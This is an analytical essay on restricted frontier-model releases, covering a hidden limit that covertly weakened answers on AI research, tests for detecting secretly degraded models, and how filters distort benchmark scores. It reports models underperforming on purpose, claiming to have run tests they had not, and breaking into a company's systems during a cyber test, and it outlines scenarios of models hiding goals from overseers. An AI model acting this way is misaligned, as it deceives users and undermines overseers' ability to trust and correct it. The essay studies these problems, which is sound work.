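AI safety researchers were among those affected. Much of their work involves training models or studying their internals, which can look very similar to frontier development. The LessWrong author asked many friends in the field whether their research would trigger the limit. Almost none could tell, so they were extremely hesitant to use Fable 5.

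Hidden limits can also corrupt results that other people rely on. Critics worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model properly. If a tenth of a test's questions fall under the limit, and success on those drops by 20 percentage points, the overall score drops by two points. That could reverse the ranking of two similar models. The damage is harder to trace when a researcher uses Fable 5 to write an experiment, since a good idea may appear to fail only because the model implemented it badly.

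Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models, and few people would dispute that a company may refuse to help its competitors. Taking a competitor's money for deliberately poor work is different, because the competitor might waste an expensive training run on it. So might a customer whom the classifier had mistaken for a competitor. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, his response to the launch on Interconnects, Lambert asks why Anthropic didn't use a visible classifier, as it did for its other restricted subjects. He later credited the company with a quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

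Zvi partly defends Anthropic by arguing that every AI company inhibits some of its models' answers in ways that users can't see, for instance by training them to avoid sexual or violent material, and that sometimes even the developers don't know what their training has suppressed. That is true, so users never had a fully transparent product. But such training usually produces a refusal or a noticeably cautious answer, whereas Anthropic had planned to detect a particular kind of work and make the model worse at it without telling users.

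Safety researchers call it sandbagging when a model secretly weakens its own answers, and they put a good deal of effort into detecting it. In the same system card, Anthropic assessed the risk that the model might undermine research at other well-funded AI developers. Zvi noticed the tension between that concern and a limit designed to make the model less useful for such research. When Anthropic dropped the hidden limit, it also removed a footnote in that part of the card, which discussed the alignment of models with the earlier safeguards.

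### The concerns recorded in the system card

Anthropic left one account of the hidden limit in the revised card. Section 7.6, on model welfare (whether an AI system has interests its developer ought to consider), describes the limit as a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

Early prototypes of the limit had caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic called apparent distress. Anthropic compared the behaviour to "answer thrashing", in which a model works out one answer but keeps writing another. It then looked for signs of distress by monitoring the model's text and probing its activations. It found no increase in these signs with the launched version of the limit, compared with the model without it.

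Anthropic also wanted to know whether the limit went against the model's preferences. It gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them, partly by hand and partly with automated questions. Mythos 5 raised various concerns. Anthropic says the central ones had been resolved by launch, but doesn't specify them in that section of the card. Mythos 5 preferred the visible fallback that replaced the limit, though it expressed some concerns about that too.

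In *Fable and Mythos*, Zvi doubts the finding that the launched version caused no additional distress. Zvi thinks such a limit obviously distresses Claude and that Anthropic missed a direct warning, but the post offers no measurements to counter Anthropic's. Nobody knows whether signs of distress correspond to any experience, and what a model says in an interview depends heavily on how the interviewer asks. Anthropic also found Mythos 5 unusually sceptical of its own reports.

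Anthropic wanted to reduce one ability slightly, but at first produced a prototype that repeatedly failed to reason properly. Weakening a model smoothly is evidently hard, and a clumsy attempt may leave traces that a user could notice.

### Could outsiders have detected it?

The critics learned of the limit from Anthropic's system card. If the company had left it out, they would have had to infer it from their impressions of the answers, which are unreliable. In April 2026, users had complained that Claude was getting worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned habituation as one explanation, meaning that people's expectations rise over time and they notice more flaws. After the system card came out, many people on social media were confident that the limit affected far more than 0.03% of traffic, but they would probably have been confident whether or not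 they were right.

Statistical tests can do better. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed one in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) for a related problem. Many companies host the same downloadable models, and a host can save money by running a compressed or altered copy without telling its customers. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy, collects several answers from each, and calculates:

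D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are answers from the host, y and y′ are answers from the trusted copy, and k measures how alike two answers are. If both sets come from the same model, answers are as similar across the two sets as within them, and D is close to zero. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting the alterations the researchers tried. In summer 2024, it found that 11 of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

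Later studies have tried to catch providers that actively avoid detection. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that tests based only on the text of answers work poorly when a provider makes subtle changes or substitutes another model for only some requests. The probabilities the model assigns to each word are more revealing, but providers often don't supply them. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed a test whose queries resemble ordinary use, so that a provider can't easily recognise the tester and serve the advertised model only during the test.

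These methods work better on a downloadable model than on Fable 5, because outsiders have no trusted copy of Fable 5 for comparison. The hidden limit also affected very few prompts, so a general set of test questions would not reveal it. Secure hardware can certify which weights a company is running, but a steering vector or an altered prompt leaves those weights unchanged, so the certificate would also have to cover the surrounding software.

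Sampling requests at random is very unlikely to reveal the limit. If it affects 0.03% of traffic, a tester would need to send about 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance of getting even one weakened answer (1 − 0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.95). The tester probably wouldn't recognise it, since a weakened answer looks like any other. A customer who never works on AI development could send millions of requests without getting one.

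A tester who suspects a particular subject can do much better by concentrating on it. Suppose a model would normally complete 80% of a set of tasks but completes only 60% with the limit on. The number of tasks needed for each of the two versions is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The success rates p₁ and p₂ are 0.8 and 0.6. The number 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is about 80 tasks per version. The number rises quickly as the effect gets smaller:

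| What the tester samples | Success without and with the limit | Tasks needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted tasks, all affected | 80% and 60% | About 80 |
| Targeted tasks, only half affected | 80% and 70% | About 290 |
| Targeted tasks, all mildly affected | 80% and 75% | About 1,100 |
| Random traffic, 0.03% affected | 80% and 79.994% | About 700 million |

The last row is based on the assumption that success on the affected requests falls by 20 points, as in the first row. The arithmetic also supports Anthropic's point about probing. An attacker can test a visible filter with one request, but needs scores of graded tasks to learn whether a hidden limit applies to one type of request. An honest user needs just as many to check the service.

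The calculation also assumes that the tester can compare the model with and without the limit, but outsiders couldn't switch it off. They could instead write pairs of tasks that need the same skill, one about training a language model and the other about something else, such as running a weather simulation on the same number of chips. Fable 5 might do worse on the first kind because those tasks are harder, so the tester would also need to give both sets to another company's model. If the second model completed 80% of both sets, the tester would need about 140 tasks for each of the four combinations of model and task set to detect the same 20-point fall. Research groups could run that many, though writing well-matched pairs would take skill.

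Even a clear result would only show that Fable 5 was unusually weak in one area. Less training in that area could also explain the weakness, as could a software fault that affected only some requests. Anthropic could find the cause by running the same tasks with the limit on and off, but outsiders would have to trust the result it reported.

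## Is the motive safety, cost or competition?

Anthropic gave a safety reason for limiting Fable 5's help with AI research, but critics thought the company was protecting its lead. The same argument comes up over most weakened releases. A company may restrict a model to prevent misuse, save scarce computing power, or gain an advantage over customers and rivals, and a single restriction can serve all three aims. Most of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, so OpenAI's and Google's motives are harder to judge.

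### The safety case

In March 2026, before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic accidentally left a draft of the announcement in a public data store. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic described the model in the draft as far ahead of any other at cyber tasks, and planned to release it early to organisations that could use it to strengthen their own software. Anthropic therefore had its safety reason before anyone had criticised the release. But the draft was publicity material, so it is weaker evidence of motive than a private memo would be.

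The plan is to give defenders a powerful model early, so that they can repair many of the flaws it can find before attackers have the same help. Defenders need the head start because they have to find a flaw, write a fix and get people to install it, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that Mythos had found 271 new flaws in Firefox and thousands in private companies' software. Attackers were already using weaker models. Anthropic had caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code in a campaign against roughly 30 organisations.

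A head start justifies a delay but not a lasting restriction. The case for lasting filters is that many organisations are slow to install fixes, and that each stronger model will find flaws the last one missed. Anthropic also tried its cyber blocks on the weaker Opus 4.7 before it released Fable 5, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to charge more for its strongest model.

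Amodei also said withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially. Outsiders can't easily check that, and the loss would have been small if Anthropic lacked the computers to serve many more customers.

### Scarce computing power

The leaked draft also cited cost, calling Mythos "very expensive for us to serve" and saying Anthropic would make it much more efficient before any general release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic’s Success Sparks Server Crunch* reported that Anthropic's annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of the year, and that its services had become less reliable because server capacity wasn't keeping up. Amodei said the company had planned for computing needs to grow tenfold in a year. Revenue then more than tripled in one quarter, a rate of roughly eightyfold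 a year.

*Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, from the technology business newsletter Stratechery, treats this as an opportunity cost problem. Chips that serve one customer can't serve another at the same time, so a company short of chips has to choose its customers. Subscribers are the least attractive customers for an expensive model because they pay a flat fee. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* cites an estimate that a $200 subscription could buy $8,000 worth of Claude usage, so a subscriber who used all of it would pay 2.5% of the list price.

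Fable 5's launch terms fit this account well. Customers who paid by the token got full access immediately. Anthropic included the model in subscriptions only until 22 June. After that, subscribers would have to buy credits to use it until Anthropic had enough capacity.

Anthropic had also weakened a product that spring in a way that happened to save computing power. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. It said the aim was to shorten waiting times, and later called this the wrong tradeoff (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). A bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning and an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool uses made the product worse still. Many users suspected Anthropic was rationing computing power. Anthropic admitted that demand had strained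 its infrastructure but said it never degrades its models on purpose. Less reasoning saves both time and computing power, so the lower setting is consistent with either motive.

Cost is a good explanation for the delay to Mythos and the staged subscriptions, but a poor one for the filters, since exploit code costs about as much per token to produce as any other code. Fallback saves a little because Fable 5's price was about twice that of the Opus models, as Interconnects noted. If 5% of Fable's work went to a model that cost half as much to run, Anthropic would save about 2.5%, minus the cost of the classifiers. It could have saved much more by not offering Fable to subscribers at all.

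### The economics of damaged goods

A company can profit from making a product worse even if the worse version costs just as much to produce. Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, observed that manufacturers sometimes damage part of their output to charge different customers different prices. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) gives the example of two Sharp DVD players. The cheaper one could also play European discs, but Sharp had covered the necessary button on the remote control with plastic. Enthusiasts discovered that they could cut a hole in the cover.

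Suppose an AI company has two possible customers, A and B, and an extra copy costs nothing to supply. Each customer buys at most one version. The table shows the most each would pay.

| | A, full version | A, weak version | B, full version | B, weak version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 100 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Second case | 100 | 60 | 60 | 55 |

In the first case, a company that sells only the full version can charge 45 and earn 90 from both customers, or charge 100 and sell only to A. It charges 100 because that earns more, so B doesn't get the product.

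Now the company adds a weak version at 40, which B buys. A could also buy it, and would gain 10 by paying 40 for something worth 50 to A. To keep A on the full version, the company has to leave A a gain of at least 10, so it can charge no more than 90 for that version. At those prices it earns 130 in total, 30 more than before. A is better off by 10, and B is no worse off and now has a product. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, because somebody gains and nobody loses.

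The second case ends differently because B would pay 60 for the full version. If the company sells only that version, it earns the most by charging 60 and selling to both customers, for a total of 120. If it adds a weak version at 55, A could gain 5 by buying it, so the company can charge at most 95 for the full version. It then sells the full version to A and the weak one to B, and earns 150.

| | First case, full only | First case, both versions | Second case, full only | Second case, both versions |
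|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's revenue | 100 | 130 | 120 | 150 |
| A's gain | 0 | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| B's gain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total value | 100 | 140 | 160 | 155 |

This time the company's extra profit comes from A. The total value falls by 5 because B now has a weakened version worth 5 less than the full version B had before. Whether a weakened version helps the public therefore depends on what the company would otherwise have sold, and to whom.

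Damaging a product doesn't always pay. McAfee showed that, with a whole range of customers, it pays when this ratio falls as v rises, near the price the company would charge for the full version alone:

(λ(v) − c) / (v − c)

Here v is what a customer would pay for the full version, λ(v) is what they would pay for the weak one, and c is the cost of supplying either. The damage has to remove a larger share of the value for high-paying customers than for others. In the first case above, the weak version is worth 50% of the full one to A and 89% to B. If it were worth 80% to both, A would pay 80 for it and B would pay 36. To sell to both, the company would have to charge 36 for the weak version and 56 for the full one. It would earn 92, less than the 100 it gets from A alone.

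The ideal damaged good gives low-paying customers everything they need but lacks what high-paying customers want most. Fable 5 comes close to this. It does nearly everything an accountant could need, but it is of little use to a security firm that wants to test its clients' defences. Anthropic would hardly need to change the design if it wanted to charge such firms more.

But Anthropic doesn't charge vetted customers more per token. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page listed $8 and $40, and CloudZero, which sells software for tracking such costs, confirmed that Fable 5.2 has the same prices. A customer who fails the vetting also can't get the restricted version by paying more.

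Anthropic's pricing history also suggests that it wasn't using the filters to sort customers by wealth. Stratechery noted that Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to companies with plenty of money to spend. When the public version arrived in June, Anthropic let those customers move to Mythos 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. A company sorting customers by wealth would have kept the old price for the unfiltered model.

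Simple price discrimination looks like a poor explanation for the cyber and biology filters, because the restricted and public versions have the same list price. Restricted access may still bring in more money, since security firms may use far more tokens than ordinary customers and early access may persuade a large company to sign a long contract. People who can't get the restricted version receive no discount for the weaker one. An independent security consultant who fails the vetting, for example, pays the full rate and is better off only if the alternative was no public release at all.

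### Keeping rivals behind

Competition explains the limit on AI research better. The original system card, which Interconnects quoted, gave a safety reason. Anthropic feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. But the same passage said the limit would also help enforce Anthropic's rule against using Claude to build competing models.

Critics concentrated on the rule, which Lambert described as "market entrenchment". Understanding AI inferred that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China. According to Goldman, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the rule greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior".

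The critics have a good point about the terms. A rule meant purely for safety would depend on how careful the other developer is, but a ban on competing models covers careful and careless competitors alike. Someone who believed that nearly all competitors were careless would want the same ban, though, and according to Stratechery, Anthropic's leaders believe something like this. On that view, they are sincere about safety, and the policies that follow from their beliefs are also good for business. It may then be impossible to say which motive is the real one. A more useful question is what the company does when safety and profit conflict.

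Anthropic has acted against its apparent commercial interest in a few cases, though none is clear-cut. It gave Mythos Preview to Google, which sells the competing Gemini models, so in cybersecurity it helped a rival. But Google also invests in Anthropic and supplies it with chips. Amodei said that cutting off customers in China had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars, then a significant part of its revenue. This shows that the company will give up sales, but the cutoff also kept its models away from Chinese competitors.

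Anthropic has another commercial reason to restrict access, because cheap copies of its models weaken its power to set prices. Stratechery listed protection from such copies among the benefits to Anthropic of not releasing Mythos broadly. This reason applies less to Fable 5, since anyone can buy its answers on most subjects.

Stratechery suspected another motive in June. It expected Anthropic to eventually train on the data it had begun to keep for 30 days, because records of real work are so valuable for improving a model. Anthropic has since let eligible businesses use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. If it had wanted the records for training, it would be very unlikely to have exempted business customers, whose work is probably the most valuable.

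### The case against delaying only the public release

Even a company with the best motives might be making a mistake. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, argues that holding back the public version can increase danger if the company carries on using the strong model itself. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, written about four months after Anthropic's staff had started using Mythos, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

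1. A company finishes a strong model and gives it to its own researchers while the public waits.
2. The model does more and more of the work of building its successor.
3. If the model has harmful goals, or serves the goals of a few people, it can pass them on to the successor.
4. By the time the company tests the successor for public release, the successor may be able to hide those goals, and the company may depend on it too much to stop.

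A safety check just before public release would then come too late. Governments, outside researchers and ordinary users would have no experience with the strongest models, so they would be less likely to notice the danger. According to the post, programmes like Project Glasswing probably do not help much with this, because a limited release provides few of the benefits of a public one. The post recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

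The argument is partly about power. If one company has a much better research tool than everyone else, it can use the tool to build an even better one, and its lead may keep growing. In the worst case, a small group could use AI to take control of a country or the world. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, made a related complaint about Fable 5, writing that Anthropic allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research while hindering anyone else who tried.

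The same delay matters more as progress speeds up. If models improve by one point a month on some scale, a public version four months behind trails by four points, but at three points a month it trails by twelve. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the delay itself to grow. A public release requires filters, legal work, agreements with cloud companies, and training in tasks such as designing slides. A company needs none of these to use a model for its own research.

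There is some evidence that Anthropic's staff already have more capable models than the public. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to compare what each group could use between late February and late September 2026. The staff's models were ahead by about 5 points on average on a capability index, or 5.4 after adjusting for Fable 5's suspension. Models kept secret can still cause harm outside the company. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models had caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

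An obvious objection to public release is that it helps criminals. The AI Futures post accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. It says the effect over one to five years is unclear, and that delay probably makes misuse worse in the longer run, though this is uncertain. It adds that society might be less prepared if public models later improved in a sudden jump than if they had improved gradually. The post described the risk of catastrophe from Mythos-level models as quite low and favoured releasing Mythos soon after training. But that judgement is about global catastrophes, while Anthropic was worried about a wave of cyberattacks, which could do enormous damage without threatening civilisation. Someone who gives those attacks more weight could accept most of the post's argument and still want defenders to have a few months' head start.

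Public release also helps other companies build dangerous AI sooner, by giving them a better research assistant and a model to copy. The post calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of its position, and suggests that a public version could block its use for frontier AI research, as Anthropic had begun to do. That would slow competitors but also protect the company's lead, which was Howard's complaint. People will disagree about such a filter for as long as they disagree about whether it is worse for competitors to build dangerous AI sooner or for one company to keep its lead.

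The post includes one more argument against its own case, that delaying public release might be a first step towards delaying internal use and could be easier politically. Its only request is that people who support delays for this reason admit it, at least to themselves.

Part of the objection is weaker when the company also releases a weakened public version. Fable 5 gave everyone most of the model's general abilities on the day that selected customers got Mythos 5, so people could see for themselves how capable the model was. The objection is much stronger against the earlier decision to withhold Mythos Preview, when the public had nothing comparable.

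Patel's proposal relies on this difference. A company could use a model to build its successor only after the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days, but the public version could have filters and refuse to do AI research. If the 90 days ran from Fable 5's launch, ignoring its suspension, Anthropic could not have used a Mythos-class model this way before 7 September. Its staff had been using an early Mythos since 24 February. Brinton would also restrict internal research to publicly released models.

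Patel argues that anything a company must fix before releasing a model to the public, it must also fix before letting the model build its successor. The argument is persuasive for a model that might deceive its monitors, since a mistake would do more harm in a data centre full of such models than on a customer's laptop. It is less persuasive for misuse, because the company knows its own researchers and can watch them, while the public includes people who would like to attack a hospital. A model could be safe enough for the researchers and too dangerous for the public, especially if its filters can't reliably block misuse.

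### What would tell the motives apart?

Some of the most visible evidence fits more than one motive. Anthropic has loosened its filters since July, which could be because it learned to block dangerous requests more precisely or because customers were leaving for less restrictive models. Even if a company relaxed its filters after a rival released an equally strong model, its motive would be hard to tell. A company that cared about safety could relax them because blocking the skill no longer prevented much harm, and one that cared about sales could do so to keep its customers.

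Profit doesn't always favour withholding, either. Employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would release unsafe models for the sake of profit, while Fable 5's critics thought profit was the reason for the restrictions. A useful test has to involve a decision on which the motives would lead to different actions:

| Decision | If the motive is safety | If it is cost | If it is competition |
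|---|---|---|---|
| New data centres open but the filters are no better | Keep the restrictions | Widen access soon | Keep the restrictions |
| A firm passes every check and asks for the unfiltered model | Charge about the same | Charge more only if it costs more to run | Charge as much as the firm will pay |
| A rival's security team asks for access | Apply the usual checks | Sell if there is capacity | Refuse, or delay |
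| A careful university group wants help training a large model | Help after checks | Sell if there is capacity | Refuse if the results could help rivals |
| The company's own researchers want the newest model | Wait for safety tests | Weigh the request against paying customers | Give it to them at once |

Anthropic's equal prices fit the safety column in the second row. The fourth row would be more informative about the disputed limit on AI research. Anthropic has verification programmes for security and biology, and it could offer a similar one to academic and non-profit AI researchers. If it refused groups with good safeguards and no product to sell, the rivalry explanation would be much stronger.

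Outsiders would also have to leave out delays that the company didn't choose, since those reflect what officials wanted and reveal little about the company's reasons. US export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June, and the AI Futures post says the government also restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

A company's treatment of its own researchers may be the best test of its motive, because limiting their use of a model slows its research and brings in no customers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. Amodei has gone further and suggested a law requiring developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to build a better one. A law would bind Anthropic's competitors too, so supporting it puts the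 company at relatively little disadvantage. If Anthropic adopted the waiting period by itself, it would give up part of its research lead, which would be very hard to explain as an attempt to stay ahead.

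## What do outside tests of the public version show about the stronger one?

Outsiders need some idea of what a company's stronger model can do to judge whether the company holds back too much or too little, but most can test only the public version. They might take a score for Fable 5 as evidence of how much help customers get, what the model can do with its filters off, or what Anthropic's best model can do.

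Test results for the public version can differ greatly from those for the stronger one. ProgramBench asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 84% after one session and 93% after five. Fable 5 has the same weights, but its filters block the tasks, as Zvi noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, so a customer gets either a fallback answer from Opus 4.8 or no answer. A score of zero would be accurate for the product without the fallback but would greatly understate what the underlying model can do.

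Anthropic's best model may be unknown to outsiders. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an internal research model had broken into a real company's systems during a cyber test. It later said this model was roughly as capable as Mythos 5, a claim the public can't check.

A public score is most useful as a minimum for the unfiltered model's ability. The unfiltered model can solve any problem that Fable 5 solves by itself, but when Fable 5 fails, the model may lack the skill or a filter may have intervened.

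### How blocked tasks change a score

When a filter blocks some of the tasks in a test, the result depends on how the tester counts them:

observed score = (1 − b) × s + b × f

A public version's test score depends on how the tester records the tasks that the filter blocks. Suppose a model scores 0.70 on the tasks it is allowed to do, and the filter blocks 26% of the test. If blocked tasks count as failures, the observed score is 0.74 × 0.70 = 0.52. If an older model takes over the blocked tasks and gets 40% of them right, the score is 0.52 + 0.26 × 0.40 = 0.62. A tester who leaves out the blocked tasks would report 0.70.

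None of these is the unfiltered model's score, which would be (1 − b) × s + b × u, where u is its score on the blocked tasks. The filter therefore hides a difference of b × (u − f). A careful outsider can measure b, s and f, but not u. Leaving out the blocked tasks means assuming that u equals s, which is doubtful because filters block tasks by subject.

For *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Vals AI ran the model with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, then recalculated the scores, counting every fallback task as a failure. The last two columns are calculated from its figures.

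| Test | Tasks that used a fallback | Score with fallback | Score if those tasks count as failures | Implied score on the other tasks | Implied score on fallback tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 42% | 16% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86% | 70% |

On SRE Bench, the same product could reasonably score 11%, 23% or 42%. The highest figure comes closest to measuring Fable 5.1 working alone, but it is based on only 67 tasks, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points. The filters also rated those tasks the least suspicious, so the score may be a poor guide to the model's performance on subjects that Anthropic restricts.

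A good fallback model can almost completely hide a model's refusals in a test score. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. With refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and dropped from second place to 94th. The difference means that Opus 4.8 answered at least 38% of the test, and more if it got any of its questions wrong.

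Anthropic's own tests have the same problem. When it launched Opus 5, it ran several models five times on each of FrontierBench's 74 hard command-line tasks, which emphasize science and engineering. Fable 5 scored 33.7%, but its filters flagged 42% of its API calls, across 26% of the trials, and Opus 4.8 took over. Anthropic doesn't explain how it scored those trials, but the handover suggests that it graded the final work rather than recording a zero.

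Opus 4.8 scored 18.7% on the whole test by itself. If it did equally well on the flagged trials, Fable 5's score on the others was:

s = (0.337 − 0.26 × 0.187) / 0.74 ≈ 0.39

The true figure could be higher. All the flagged calls came from 26% of the trials, so those trials contained at least 42% of the calls and were at least 1.6 times as long as the average trial. They may have involved harder tasks, on which Opus 4.8 would have done worse than usual. If every flagged trial failed, s would be about 46%.

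This affects the comparison with Opus 5, which scored 44.4% and triggered a filter in 4% of trials. Opus 5 leads Fable 5 by nearly 11 points, but the lead would shrink to about five if the unfiltered model also scored 39% on the flagged tasks. Under the same assumption about Opus 4.8, the unfiltered model could score anywhere from 29%, if it failed all the flagged tasks, to 55%, if it solved them all. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.5% without triggering a filter, so it beat Fable 5 as a product, but the test can't show which company has the better model.

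One way to make a fairer comparison is to score every model only on the tasks that the filter did not block. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, did this for Fable 5. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks where Opus 4.8 had stepped in, and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that Opus 4.8 stepped in on about 15% of tasks. Agents' Last Exam reports refusals on about 35%, so it presumably counted the two things differently. Anyone correcting a published score for blocking needs to know which count to use.

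### Testing a moving target

A company can change its filters without changing the model, so a score can go out of date while the model's name stays the same. When Fable 5 returned in July with its new cyber classifier, it scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, about 10 points lower than in June. Mercor, which publishes the test, attributed the drop mainly to the classifier sending more harmless coding work to Opus 4.8.

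If Opus 4.8 scored its usual 45.3% on the diverted tasks, the new filter would have had to divert about half the test to cause such a drop. That seems like a lot for a test of ordinary software work. Perhaps Opus 4.8 found the diverted tasks unusually hard, or perhaps changing models halfway through a task lowered the score further.

Refusal rates also depend on the harness, the program that gives the model its tools and passes results back to it. On one benchmark of biological data analysis, LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on most of LatchBio's benchmarks. A tester therefore can't correct one group's score with the refusal rate that another group measured.

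When Claude Code fell back to Opus 4.8, it recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done what. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's 30-day storage rule would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

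A published score can also overstate the public version's performance, as with the unreleased Llama 4 models that Meta used for benchmarks. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that Meta had tried 27 private variants on Arena before the release. Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. If 27 identical models each had a rating with a random error of about 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high.

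### Testing with the safeguards off

Developers avoid much of this problem by testing the model without its safeguards. This also shows what capabilities someone would get by stealing the model or successfully jailbreaking it. But unlike a helpful-only version, a model without classifiers may still have been trained to refuse. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models in those evaluations ran without classifiers but kept their ordinary safety training. A low score in such a test could partly reflect that training rather than a lack of ability.

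In its tests for biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic (2026) used an early helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5, a copy saved partway through training. Experts used it to look for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic ran the automated tests for known biological weapons on it. Anthropic also used it in uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people. In one trial, seven chemists worked with the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic used the final Mythos 5 for its automated tests on novel weapons, where it did not expect refusals to affect the results.

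Anthropic considered the early snapshot representative, but the public can't compare it with the finished model. The helpful-only version also considered refusing, or did worse than it could, on a small fraction of the harmful or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic didn't think this changed its conclusions, but it shows that removing safety training doesn't guarantee full effort.

Scores can also be low for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on its long virology tasks as notable. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 on one of these tasks, and the newer Mythos 5 scored 0.77. Mythos 5 had written shorter answers and skipped small steps that earn credit under the marking scheme, so Anthropic reasonably didn't regard the drop as a real loss of ability. But someone who looked only at the threshold would have concluded that the stronger model was safer.

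In another test, models had to speed up the training of a small language model. Opus 4.7 achieved an average speedup of 51 times and its successor, Opus 4.8, only 33 times. The transcripts showed that Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one more round of improvements and decided that the result was good enough. Its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. A tester who pushed it to continue might have recovered much of the difference, which is why elicitation matters so much. (The original published figure for Opus 4.7 was 35 times. Anthropic later discovered that the result depended on which processor a run happened to get.)

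The biggest problem may be that some tests have become too easy. METR ran a pre-release snapshot of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but part of the evidence for this came from Anthropic. METR said it would need more time, more tests and more information from the company to judge this more confidently.

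Anthropic's own tests of AI research skills were also too easy. Mythos 5 passed the highest threshold on all but one, so the company stopped relying on them to show that a model falls short. It relied more on its daily use of the model, including a review of 886 internal uses that found cases where the model invented details or claimed to have run tests it hadn't. This is probably better evidence than an easy benchmark, but outsiders can't repeat it.

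### Judging a weaker model by a stronger one

A developer with several models doesn't always test each one from scratch. For Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that neither could automate AI research partly by using what it called "a bound inherited from a more capable prior model". The argument goes as follows:

1. The stronger model falls short of a dangerous level of ability.
2. The weaker model is no better than the stronger one at the skills that matter.
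3. So the weaker model also falls short.

The reasoning is valid and saves a lot of work. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for a model that doesn't advance the frontier, because it thinks the trials are unlikely to change the result. But the second step needs evidence about the particular skills, since one model can be better than another at one skill and worse at a different one.

Opus 5 can reasonably be described as generally weaker than Mythos 5, but it may not be weaker at every dangerous skill. Anthropic judged it no more capable overall than Fable 5, yet it did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology and chemistry tests, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger in biology and chemistry. Opus 5 also completed AISI's simpler network attack more often than Mythos 5 did.

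Even the ranking of models by general capability can be uncertain. On Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (95% range 157.3 to 165.4) and the best snapshot of Mythos Preview scored 158.9 (95% range 156.2 to 162.8). The two ranges mostly overlap.

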